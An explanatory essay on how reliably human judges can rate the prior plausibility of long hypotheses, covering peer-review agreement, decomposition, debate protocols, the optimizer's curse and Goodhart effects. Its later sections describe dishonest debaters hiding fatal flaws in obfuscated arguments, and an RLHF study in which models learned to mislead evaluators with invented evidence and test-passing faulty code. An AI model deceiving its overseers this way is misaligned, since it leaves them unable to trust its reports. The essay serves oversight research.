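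### What more reviewers add

Averaging several reviewers makes the result more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts by how much. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When r is 0.30, the formula gives a reliability of 0.9/1.6, or 0.56, for the average of three reviewers' ratings and 3/3.7, or 0.81, for the average of ten. The formula works because averaging k ratings divides the variance of the reviewers' personal errors by k but leaves the variance of their common view unchanged. With ten reviewers, the error variance falls from 70 units to 7, while the common variance stays at 30.

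Nearly every NeurIPS paper had at least three reviews, and the committees' average scores correlated at about 0.58. Assuming three reviewers per committee, this implies a reliability of about 0.31 for one reviewer. The Norwegian panels had average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65 with nearly five reviews per application, which implies roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for one reviewer.

The formula assumes that the reviewers are equally reliable, that their personal errors are unrelated, and that the new documents vary as much as the old ones. It also counts everything the reviewers have in common, including their biases, as common variance. If they all overrate complicated mathematics, that shared preference raises the reliability.

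Suppose that half of the common variance is a shared error unrelated to the truth. The last column of the table shows the consequences.

| Reviewers | Reliability of their average | Correlation with the truth, no shared error | Correlation with the truth, half of common variance is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

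Agreement data can't tell these two cases apart, because the reliabilities are identical. Only outcomes can.

Random disagreement alone could still cause large errors in a scheme that asks people for log priors. Suppose judges' log priors for a set of long hypotheses have a standard deviation of 10 nats and a reliability of 0.30. One judge's error is then typically 8.4 nats, and the error in the gap between two hypotheses is 11.8 nats. If the better hypothesis gains 0.01 nats on each training example, 1,000 examples can offset only 10 nats. Averaging ten judges reduces the error in the gap to 3.7 nats if their errors are independent.

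### Errors that reviewers miss

A single false statement makes a whole hypothesis false, so it matters whether readers notice one. Journals have tested whether reviewers notice errors by planting them in manuscripts. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal a fictitious drug trial with ten major errors, and 203 of them returned reviews. Reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper had identified 39% of the major errors on average, compared with 17% for those who recommended accepting it. About two-thirds of the reviewers failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

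Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger test at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and published it in 2008. They sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training some of them between papers made little difference.

Some errors are much harder to see than others, so adding reviewers mostly produces more reports of the obvious ones. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding any given error, three reviewers working independently will find 64% of the errors between them, on average, and ten will find 97%. Now suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding any error in one half of the set and a 7% chance of finding any error in the other half. The average chance is nearly the same, but three reviewers will find 54% of the errors and ten will find 76%.

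These counts may understate what reviewers noticed, since a reviewer who has found two reasons to reject a paper may not bother to list a third. A flawed trial design also differs from a false statement about the world, which a reader with the right knowledge might recognize immediately.

Reviewers also miss errors that nobody planted. Some senior reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment reported that one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had overlooked. The program chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they thought each had a fatal flaw. In two more cases, both committees knew about the same flaw but disagreed about whether it was fatal. These cases don't show how many flaws both committees missed.

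When two sets of committees reviewed the same papers, one flagged 23 for possible ethical problems and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and the same method gives a rough estimate of how many papers had ethical problems. If all the flags were justified and the committees noticed problems independently, about 169 papers (23 × 22 / 3) had a problem, and each set of committees caught around 13% of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues say reviewers were unsure which papers to flag, so many flags were probably false alarms. The true number is therefore likely to be much lower.

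### Whether scores predict later success

Reviewers can be checked against later citations as well as against one another. Cortes and Lawrence followed up the 2014 NeurIPS submissions seven years later and found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among accepted papers. Higher scores did go with more citations among the rejected papers that they could trace to other publications. They conclude that the review process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. They also estimate that about half of the variation in scores came from reviewers' subjective opinions.

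The best-known evidence for reviewers' judgment is a 2015 study of more than 130,000 NIH grants by economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents, even after they controlled for the applicant's record and institution. A year later, Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20% and found that scores within that group were a poor way to distinguish productive grants from unproductive ones.

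Both analyses can be right. Suppose scores and later success both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 across all applications. If a funder supports only the top-scoring tenth, the correlation among funded projects will be about 0.23, because their scores are similar. Researchers seldom learn what the rejected projects would have achieved, so studies of funded grants probably make reviewers look less accurate than they are.

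*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* followed 227 biomedical projects that had won funding out of 2,063 applications, with a median of ten reviewers each. Even within this selected group, projects with better average scores received more citations. The amount of disagreement between reviewers was unrelated to citations, which counts against the idea that controversial proposals are better than their average scores suggest.

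The overall evidence still favors the skeptics. Hesselberg and colleagues quote a literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". Citations are an imperfect test, because a paper can be cited often for an interesting error.

### Experts on AI safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied agreement on documents closer to those an AI overseer might have to judge. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They spent about six minutes on each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

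Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of others 53% of the time. After discussion, preferences that researchers reported with strong confidence matched those of people outside the discussion 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the combination of discussion and confidence. Discussion alone doesn't seem to have helped, since agreement across all levels of confidence was 49% afterward. As at NeurIPS, talking to each other didn't bring people's views closer to those of people in a separate discussion.

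To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's judgment on 77% of these pairs, or 83% by a stricter method that covers only 50 pairs. Because these are the clearest cases, we can infer little from them about how often experts agree on an ordinary pair.

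The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. Both the researchers and the models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway, which explains some of the gap. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

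Two of the models that scored near chance, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the strongest at carrying out many-step tasks on their own. But with only 92 pairs, chance can move a score by about ten percentage points in either direction, which Baig and colleagues say makes it hard to compare models.

The labels record what experienced researchers preferred. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have worked, so a model could lose points for a correct answer when the researchers were wrong. If researchers' errors are unrelated, 77% agreement implies that each label is correct about 87% of the time, so a model that always answered correctly would score about 87%. If researchers share a bias, that model would score lower. When Jaffe and Sherburn judged research skill by experimental results instead, the best model outperformed the best human experts, though it was choosing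 experiments one at a time with feedback.

### Rating quality and rating probability

Reviewers score documents for quality, novelty and importance, which can be very different from probability. On the 2021 NeurIPS form, the lowest of the ten ratings was "Trivial or wrong". A trivial claim has a probability near 1 and a wrong one near 0, so nobody could convert these scores into priors.

Reviewers may give a novel proposal a higher score because it seems improbable, since a result that overturned what everyone believes would be exciting. Two reviewers who agree about how likely a proposal is to work could also score it differently because one thinks the problem matters more. Asking only about probability would remove this kind of disagreement.

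Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had a language model classify the reasons for disagreement. Their results give some idea of how much disagreement would remain.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would happen, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
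| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Closer reading could resolve the misunderstandings, and an assistant could point out the earlier work. The largest category of disagreement is harder to remove, because these researchers had different priors about how AI systems behave and no one had yet run the experiment.

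## Judging a long hypothesis through its parts

When a hypothesis is too long for one person to read, many people could each rate a short part of it. If someone could combine their ratings correctly, the length of the hypothesis would no longer be an obstacle. Whether this can work depends on how much we can infer about the probability of the whole from the probabilities of its parts.

### The range of possible answers

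If twenty statements each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true can be anything from 0.80 to 0.99. It is 0.99 if the statements stand or fall together. It is 0.80 if no two of them can be false at once, because the twenty separate 1% chances of an error then add up to 20%. If the statements are independent, it is 0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times, or 0.82. In general,

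1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of statement i, and a negative lower limit counts as zero.

For twenty statements, the two ends of this range are only 0.2 nats apart. At a hundred statements, the lower limit reaches zero, so ratings of single statements are consistent with any value from 0 to 0.99. To narrow the range, a judge has to know how the statements depend on one another.

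### Probabilities of small groups

In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), a discussion with Rohin Shah and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, Irving looks for a way around this. He speculates that the probability of Z might follow from the probabilities of all its groups of n statements, for some small n, and calls this the n-way assumption. If Z has a thousand statements and n = 2, there are 499,500 pairs to rate, which is too many for people but not for a network that imitates them.

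Sometimes judgments about pairs of parts are enough to work out the probability of the whole hypothesis. Suppose Z is a diary of 100 entries, each with a probability of 0.9, and an entry is 99.9% likely to be true if the one before it is. If entries before that one make no further difference, the whole diary is true with probability 0.9 × 0.999⁹⁹, or 0.82. Someone who treated the entries as independent would get 0.00003, which is too low by about ten nats.

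Irving argues that we can't assume each statement is related to only a few others. He starts with a sentence describing a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf, and changes it a little at a time, replacing "large" with "big" and "looks quite like" with "very similar to", until he arrives at "Tomatoes are usually red." If each sentence has a probability of 0.9, the first four are jointly true with a probability of about 0.9, since they mean almost the same thing. Adding the tomato sentence lowers this to about 0.81. Language models can produce such sequences with very small steps, so a sentence can be closely related to any number of others. The relationship also fades gradually, so there is no obvious place to draw a line between related and unrelated sentences.

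This rules out the shortcut, but it doesn't show that a judge has to consult every related sentence. Each entry in the diary is related to dozens of others, but the judge needs only the previous one. However, sentences about huskies can vary in many ways at once, and nobody has shown that a few of them would make the rest redundant. The sequences can also go wrong more abruptly. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes an experiment in which a model moving between two sentences produced "i can't do it" and then "i can do it". A Z that contained both would have a probability of zero.

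*Notes on Learning the Prior* also gives a counterexample to the n-way assumption itself. It uses one roll of a four-sided die and three events, each of which happens if the die lands on one of two numbers.

| Events | Each event | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the top row, all three events happen whenever the die lands on 1. In the bottom row, no number belongs to all three. The single and pairwise probabilities are the same in both rows, and they also match those of three independent coin tosses, for which the last column would be 1/8. Using larger groups doesn't fix this. Two sets of twenty statements can have the same probability for every corresponding group of nineteen, even though all twenty can be true together in only one of the sets.

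Ordinary documents can have the same structure. Suppose an account of an epidemic states on different pages that a pump opened on Monday, that the first person fell ill two days after it opened, and that the first person fell ill on Friday. Any two of these statements are consistent, but the three can't all be true. A judge who saw only two sentences at a time would miss the contradiction.

Shah expected the assumption to be only approximately true, and worried that a more capable AI system, searching more arguments, would eventually find ones that exploit its inaccuracy. As one remedy, Shah suggested increasing n as the systems improve. Irving replied that an inexact assumption can still be safe. Engineers rely on computer arithmetic that rounds every number because they can prove that the rounding errors stay small, and no input, however cleverly chosen, can break the proof. If someone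 worked out how badly the n-way assumption can fail, they could leave a safety margin. Shah accepted this, though Irving admitted he wasn't sure the scheme would work at all.

### Experiments on splitting an estimate

Psychologists have mostly studied decomposition with quantities rather than probabilities. Someone who doesn't know how many bicycle tires a country buys each year can estimate the population, the number of bicycles per person and the tires each bicycle needs, then multiply. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested when this helps, using ten problems and 280 people. Splitting the problem improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. On other problems it often made the estimates worse.

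Splitting a hypothesis into parts can help when people estimate the parts much more accurately than the whole. Suppose their direct guesses are typically off by 3 nats, a factor of 20, but they can estimate the probability of each of three components to within 0.7 nats, a factor of two. If the three errors are unrelated, the product is typically off by 0.7 × √3, or 1.2 nats. But if their direct guesses were typically off by only 1 nat, splitting would make the estimate worse.

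The prior of a long hypothesis is certainly extreme and uncertain, so these results are mildly encouraging. But the people in such experiments had an easier job, because the researchers gave them a short formula that was correct by definition. Someone judging Z has to take the other 999 statements into account when they reach the thousandth.

People also fail to notice what a breakdown leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons a car might not start. Its main branches included the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and "all other problems". People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a tree without three of the branches, to which the first group had attributed another 39% in total. Their figure for "all other problems" should therefore have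 been about 47%, but it was only 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of error.

Edward Hirt and John Castellan later argued that people may have moved some of the missing causes to the remaining branches, for example by counting a bad spark plug as an engine problem, which would make the error look larger than it was. Still, someone rating an account of an epidemic one page at a time faces a similar risk. To judge how probable it is that the pump caused the outbreak, given the earlier pages, they have to think of causes the account never mentions. If they leave 14% for these causes instead of 47%, they overrate that one claim by half a nat.

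### A six-part argument about AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies decomposition to a long and controversial argument. To estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, Carlsmith, a philosopher, divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, and the philosopher David Thorstad.

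| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 77% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that do | 40% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 90% | 30% |
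| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 0.5% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **44%** | **0.00002%** |

The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to more than 77%, a spread of about 15 nats, even though they had all read the same report and the hypothesis had only six parts. Carlsmith's own estimate was also unstable. The product was about 1% with low figures for every premise and about 40% with high ones. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and a year later it was above 10%.

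Decomposition did show where people disagreed. Carlsmith's and Thorstad's final estimates differ by 12.4 nats, and 10.4 of those come from two premises: the difficulty of building safe systems and the step from serious damage to disempowerment. The final estimates alone would not have shown them which premises to discuss.

### Whether multiplying makes estimates too low

Several reviewers worried about what Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The complaint is that someone can make almost any conclusion look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. Carlsmith discusses three ways this could happen:

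1. People don't fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. In a world where AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, disempowerment should seem much more likely than it does today.
2. People are reluctant to give any premise a probability close to 1, so every additional premise lowers the product.
3. The conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false.

Reluctance to give probabilities near 1 can have a large effect by itself. If twenty premises each deserve 0.99 given the ones before, their product is 0.82, but a judge who never goes above 0.95 will put it at 0.36 or less. With a thousand such premises, the log of the judge's product will be at least 41 nats too low. A judge with this habit would therefore penalize a longer Z much more than its length justifies. People who rate a coherent story as a whole tend to find it too probable, so judging by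 parts may replace one bias with the opposite one.

The reviewers' numbers are consistent with the complaint. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, perhaps because he thought a catastrophe could happen in ways the premises don't cover. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, used only three premises and reached more than 77%. Soares also argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If survival takes six successes, each with probability 0.8, humanity's chance is 26%.

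Carlsmith agrees that his product is a lower limit and would raise it by a percentage point or two to allow for other scenarios. But he points out that a short argument can hide how many things have to be true, and that some conclusions do need many premises. He also restated the argument with three premises and got 5% again (65% × 35% × 20%). This is weak evidence against the bias, because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent.

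A better test would ask the same people to judge both the parts and the whole. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a similar test. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about Carlsmith's six premises and also, directly, about existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI. But the direct question differs from the conclusion of the premises, so a gap between the two answers could come from the wording as well as from multiplying the premises' probabilities.

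Carlsmith's third problem is that a catastrophe could happen by routes the argument leaves out. This doesn't affect the prior of Z, because Z is true only if all of its statements are. The other two problems, people's failure to imagine that the earlier premises are true and their reluctance to give high probabilities, apply in full.

### Amplification and debate

In amplification, a person divides a question among assistants, each of whom can divide their share again. On AXRP, Barnes described how to train a model to do the work of such a team. A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then works on a bigger task with that model's help, and a second model learns to imitate the whole team. Repeating this produces a model that imitates a very large tree of helpers. If each helper can divide a job into ten parts, five levels of splitting can cover 100,000 pages,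 with one page per part.

Debate explores only one path through such a tree. Shah sketched how two AI systems could debate the prior of a long text. One puts it at 10⁻³⁰, multiplying 10⁻¹³ for the first half by 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other accepts the figure for the first half but puts the second at 10⁻¹¹, for a total of 10⁻²⁴. They split the disputed half in the same way and repeat until they disagree about a single sentence, which takes about 20 rounds for a text of a million sentences. A person then decides which system is right about that sentence.

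Irving objected that this seems to rely on the n-way assumption with n = 2, because the AI systems do all the splitting and the person judges only one or two statements at the end. Shah replied that a person can't immediately judge a sentence given everything else in the text, so the systems would have to debate that too, and both sides could quote the rest of the text as a reference. Irving answered that people can judge the debates on only some questions, and that neither he nor Shah knew what the transcript of this debate would look like.

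A system could also contradict itself in separate debates. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to demand, and higher minimum wages only if it doesn't. A system could recommend both policies to different people without anyone noticing. Hubinger suggests letting debaters point out what their opponent would have said about another question. That works only if the inconsistency is small enough to show to a person, rather than spread over thousands of answers.

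### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a more serious problem after testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. They fixed several kinds of trickery, such as making a vague claim and reinterpreting it later. To prevent that, they added cross-examination, which let the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had gone since the claim. But they found no solution to what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong.

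Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knew how to factor it, although a quick test proves it isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to know which. Dividing the range again doesn't help. Barnes and Christiano think this example would be easy to recognize as a trick, but they produced similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, such as one about melting icebergs.

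The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a claim that supports the wrong answer, sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being false if the answer is wrong. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand, but an opponent who can't tell which ones are false has no specific claim to attack. Honest arguments were also long. Two had about 30 steps when the researchers had written out less than half of each, and judges often needed to be 99% sure of a single step to reach the right verdict. O'Hagan's taxi experiment suggests that people can't reliably make such fine distinctions.

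A long Z with one false statement has the same structure. If one of a thousand statements is false and nobody knows which, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano wrote that they had been thinking about learning the prior partly because of this limit on debate. But rating a library-sized Z would itself require debate or amplification, so the scheme has the same problem it might have helped to avoid.

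### Rewarding honest uncertainty

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that a debater can win without finding a flaw. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits it in turn. In the last round, a person judges one small claim. Alice gains points when she correctly predicts the direction of an inconsistency between Bob's estimates in successive rounds, or between his last estimate and the person's judgment.

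Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. Bob can give each of them a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1, and if she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a counter-strategy that limits her average gain from lying and needs only moderately more computation than hers. But the procedure in their proof uses the true answers to construct this counter-strategy, so nobody could run it. In practice Bob would have to learn a good strategy through training.

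An honest Alice can count on winning only if she knows the answers to all of her subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, where ρ is a modest number. A 2026 revision corrected this definition after its authors found an error in the main theorem. For example, if two-thirds of studies favor a drug, a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

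The claim that everything in Z is true is much less stable. If Z has a thousand statements and each has a 0.1% chance of being false, with never more than one false at a time, then Z is certain to be false, so ρ is 1,000. Splitting Z in half makes ρ only 2, but it takes ten splits to reach single statements, and the guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks by a factor of ρ with each split. After ten splits, the reward is about a thousand times smaller, so the method has little advantage over checking statements at random.

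Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this caution is sensible because people should distrust an argument that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise claims. Alice can lose with an unstable argument even if she is right, but the rules don't help her win if she is wrong. Prover-estimator debate would therefore be better suited to judging whether Z is mostly right than whether all of it is right, since a few errors need not change the answer to the first question.

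### Experiments with human judges

The experiments closest to rating an unreadable library use stories that the judge can't see. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about a story while two human debaters, who had the text, argued for different answers and quoted from it. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate stopped being effective when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

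More recent AI debaters have helped people whose beliefs were misleading them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it and were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a larger series of experiments, with 507 people, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the technology.

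| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate was probably real, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Voting did better. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, just as discussion did not make the NeurIPS committees agree more with each other. Confidence was informative here, unlike on the Social Science Prediction Platform. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time.

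Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. They were right 58.4% of the time, which could be chance. Someone rating Z would need to make this kind of inference constantly, because if they discover that page 12 is false, they should become less confident in every page that relies on it.

In all of these experiments the judge chose an answer to one question, and in the story experiments a debater could often settle it by quoting a passage. The contradiction between the dates when the pump opened and the first person fell ill would be harder to catch, because a debater would have to find three harmless-looking sentences and put them side by side. Nobody appears to have planted such contradictions in a long document and tested whether judges who watch a debate reach the same verdict as people who have read all of it.

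## Judging hypotheses selected to seem plausible

Imitative generalisation would keep whichever of many hypotheses people score highest, whereas the findings and ideas in the forecasting studies weren't chosen for their appeal to the people judging them. A hypothesis can score highly because it is plausible or because the judge has made a mistake about it, so even judges who are right on average will tend to overrate the hypothesis they score highest.

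### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and someone estimates each value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54. People who pick the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed by that much on average.

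Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the disappointment can't be negative on average. Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value. If c is the option with the highest estimate and b is the one that is truly best, then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than c. The last expression averages zero, so the first expression averages at least zero.

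The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is easier to identify. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the disappointment averages 0.54, and people pick the best option 73% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader pointed out a mistake in their simulation.) Errors that apply equally to every option don't contribute to the curse, because they don't affect which option people pick.

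### How much of the winner's lead is real

Suppose a judge's score for a hypothesis is its true log prior plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. If scores have a correlation of r with the truth, differences in the truth account for a fraction r² of the variance in scores. A hypothesis that scores s nats above the average candidate is then, on average, truly better by

r² × s

The remaining (1 − r²) × s is error. Nobody has measured r for long hypotheses. If r were 0.58, the correlation between market prices and replication results, r² would be 0.34, so about a third of the winner's apparent advantage would be real.

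The size of the error depends on how many candidates the search considers. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average highest value among n draws from a bell curve. In standard deviations, it is approximately

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The table assumes that the scores have a standard deviation of 10 nats, as in the earlier example of reviewers rating long hypotheses.

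| Candidates | Winner's score above average (nats) | Real advantage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.4 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 8.4 | 16.6 |
| 1,000 | 32.4 | 10.9 | 21.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 48.7 | 16.4 | 32.3 |

Widening the search from 10 candidates to 1,000 doubles both the error and the real advantage, so in this model a wider search still finds better hypotheses. The danger is adding an inflated prior score to an accurate log-likelihood. Suppose A's prior score is 22 nats higher than B's, but B fits the data better by 12 nats. If we take the scores at face value, A is ahead by 10 nats. If only a third of A's lead in prior score is real, the real lead is about 7 nats, and B should be ahead by about 5.

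### Rare but enormous errors

When errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* notes that fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above average are also at least five above it. A very high score therefore usually combines a fairly large error with a fairly high true value. If the errors have fat tails, meaning that huge ones are more common than under a bell curve, a very high score may consist almost entirely of error.

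Suppose one candidate in 1,000 contains a persuasive trick that adds 60 nats to its score but is unrelated to whether it is true. A search through 10 candidates will rarely include one with the trick, and the winner's real advantage over the average candidate will be about 5.1 nats. With 100 candidates, that advantage rises to 7.6 nats. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate contains the trick, and such a candidate will nearly always win. The winner's average real advantage therefore falls to about 4.6 nats, less than in the search through 10.

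Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent of the truth and have fat enough tails, the hypotheses that reach the required score become no better on average than ones picked at random as that score rises. If the errors have thin enough tails and there is no upper limit on how good a hypothesis can be, their average true value keeps rising.

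Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. The models' scores for tens of thousands of texts mostly looked thin-tailed, which suggests that their errors are thin-tailed too. This is mildly reassuring, but a sample of that size could easily miss a trick that appears in one text in a million, and the models only approximate human judges.

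The assumption that errors are independent of the truth may be too optimistic. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* includes an example in which judges make large errors on ordinary candidates and none on exceptional ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to ordinary candidates that the judges overrate. The errors could also be negatively correlated with the truth. If every added detail makes a hypothesis more convincing but less probable, searching for the most convincing hypothesis will find one that is less probable than a random pick.

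### Training AI on human approval

AI developers already select for human approval on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the original model so its answers get higher predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers more correct or only more convincing.

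In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. The researchers used 250 questions per task and compared the models before and after RLHF.

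| | Reading, reward model for this task | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Wen and colleagues found that the evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before, but the models had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of an evaluator's tests. One evaluator was certain that a program was correct, although it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

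Approval also became weaker evidence that an answer was correct. Even if evaluators approve every correct answer, an approval provides at most 0.9 nats of evidence when they also approve 41% of wrong answers, and at most 0.4 nats when they approve 65% of them.

When the researchers rewarded the models for correct answers instead, evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests the original rewards had taught the models to exploit human weaknesses.

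The study is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious problems with its training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (December 2025). The code cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it also cut short about a third of the programming problems. The reward models were never given the reading passages.

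Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both networks the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, the other reading setup or the programming experiment. They still think it plausible that training on approval can teach models to mislead people, but they expect the original setup greatly inflated the reported effects.

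*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes Wen and colleagues' response. They argue that cutting text short is common in practice, and say they withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, to represent people who don't have time to check a long source.

These flaws make the study more relevant to prior plausibility. A person rating a hypothesis before counting the data, much like a reward model that can't see the passage, can judge only whether the text sounds right. The results show what can happen when a search rewards plausibility and has little opportunity to improve accuracy. Chandna and colleagues' rerun suggests that the problem may disappear when it is easier to score well by being right.

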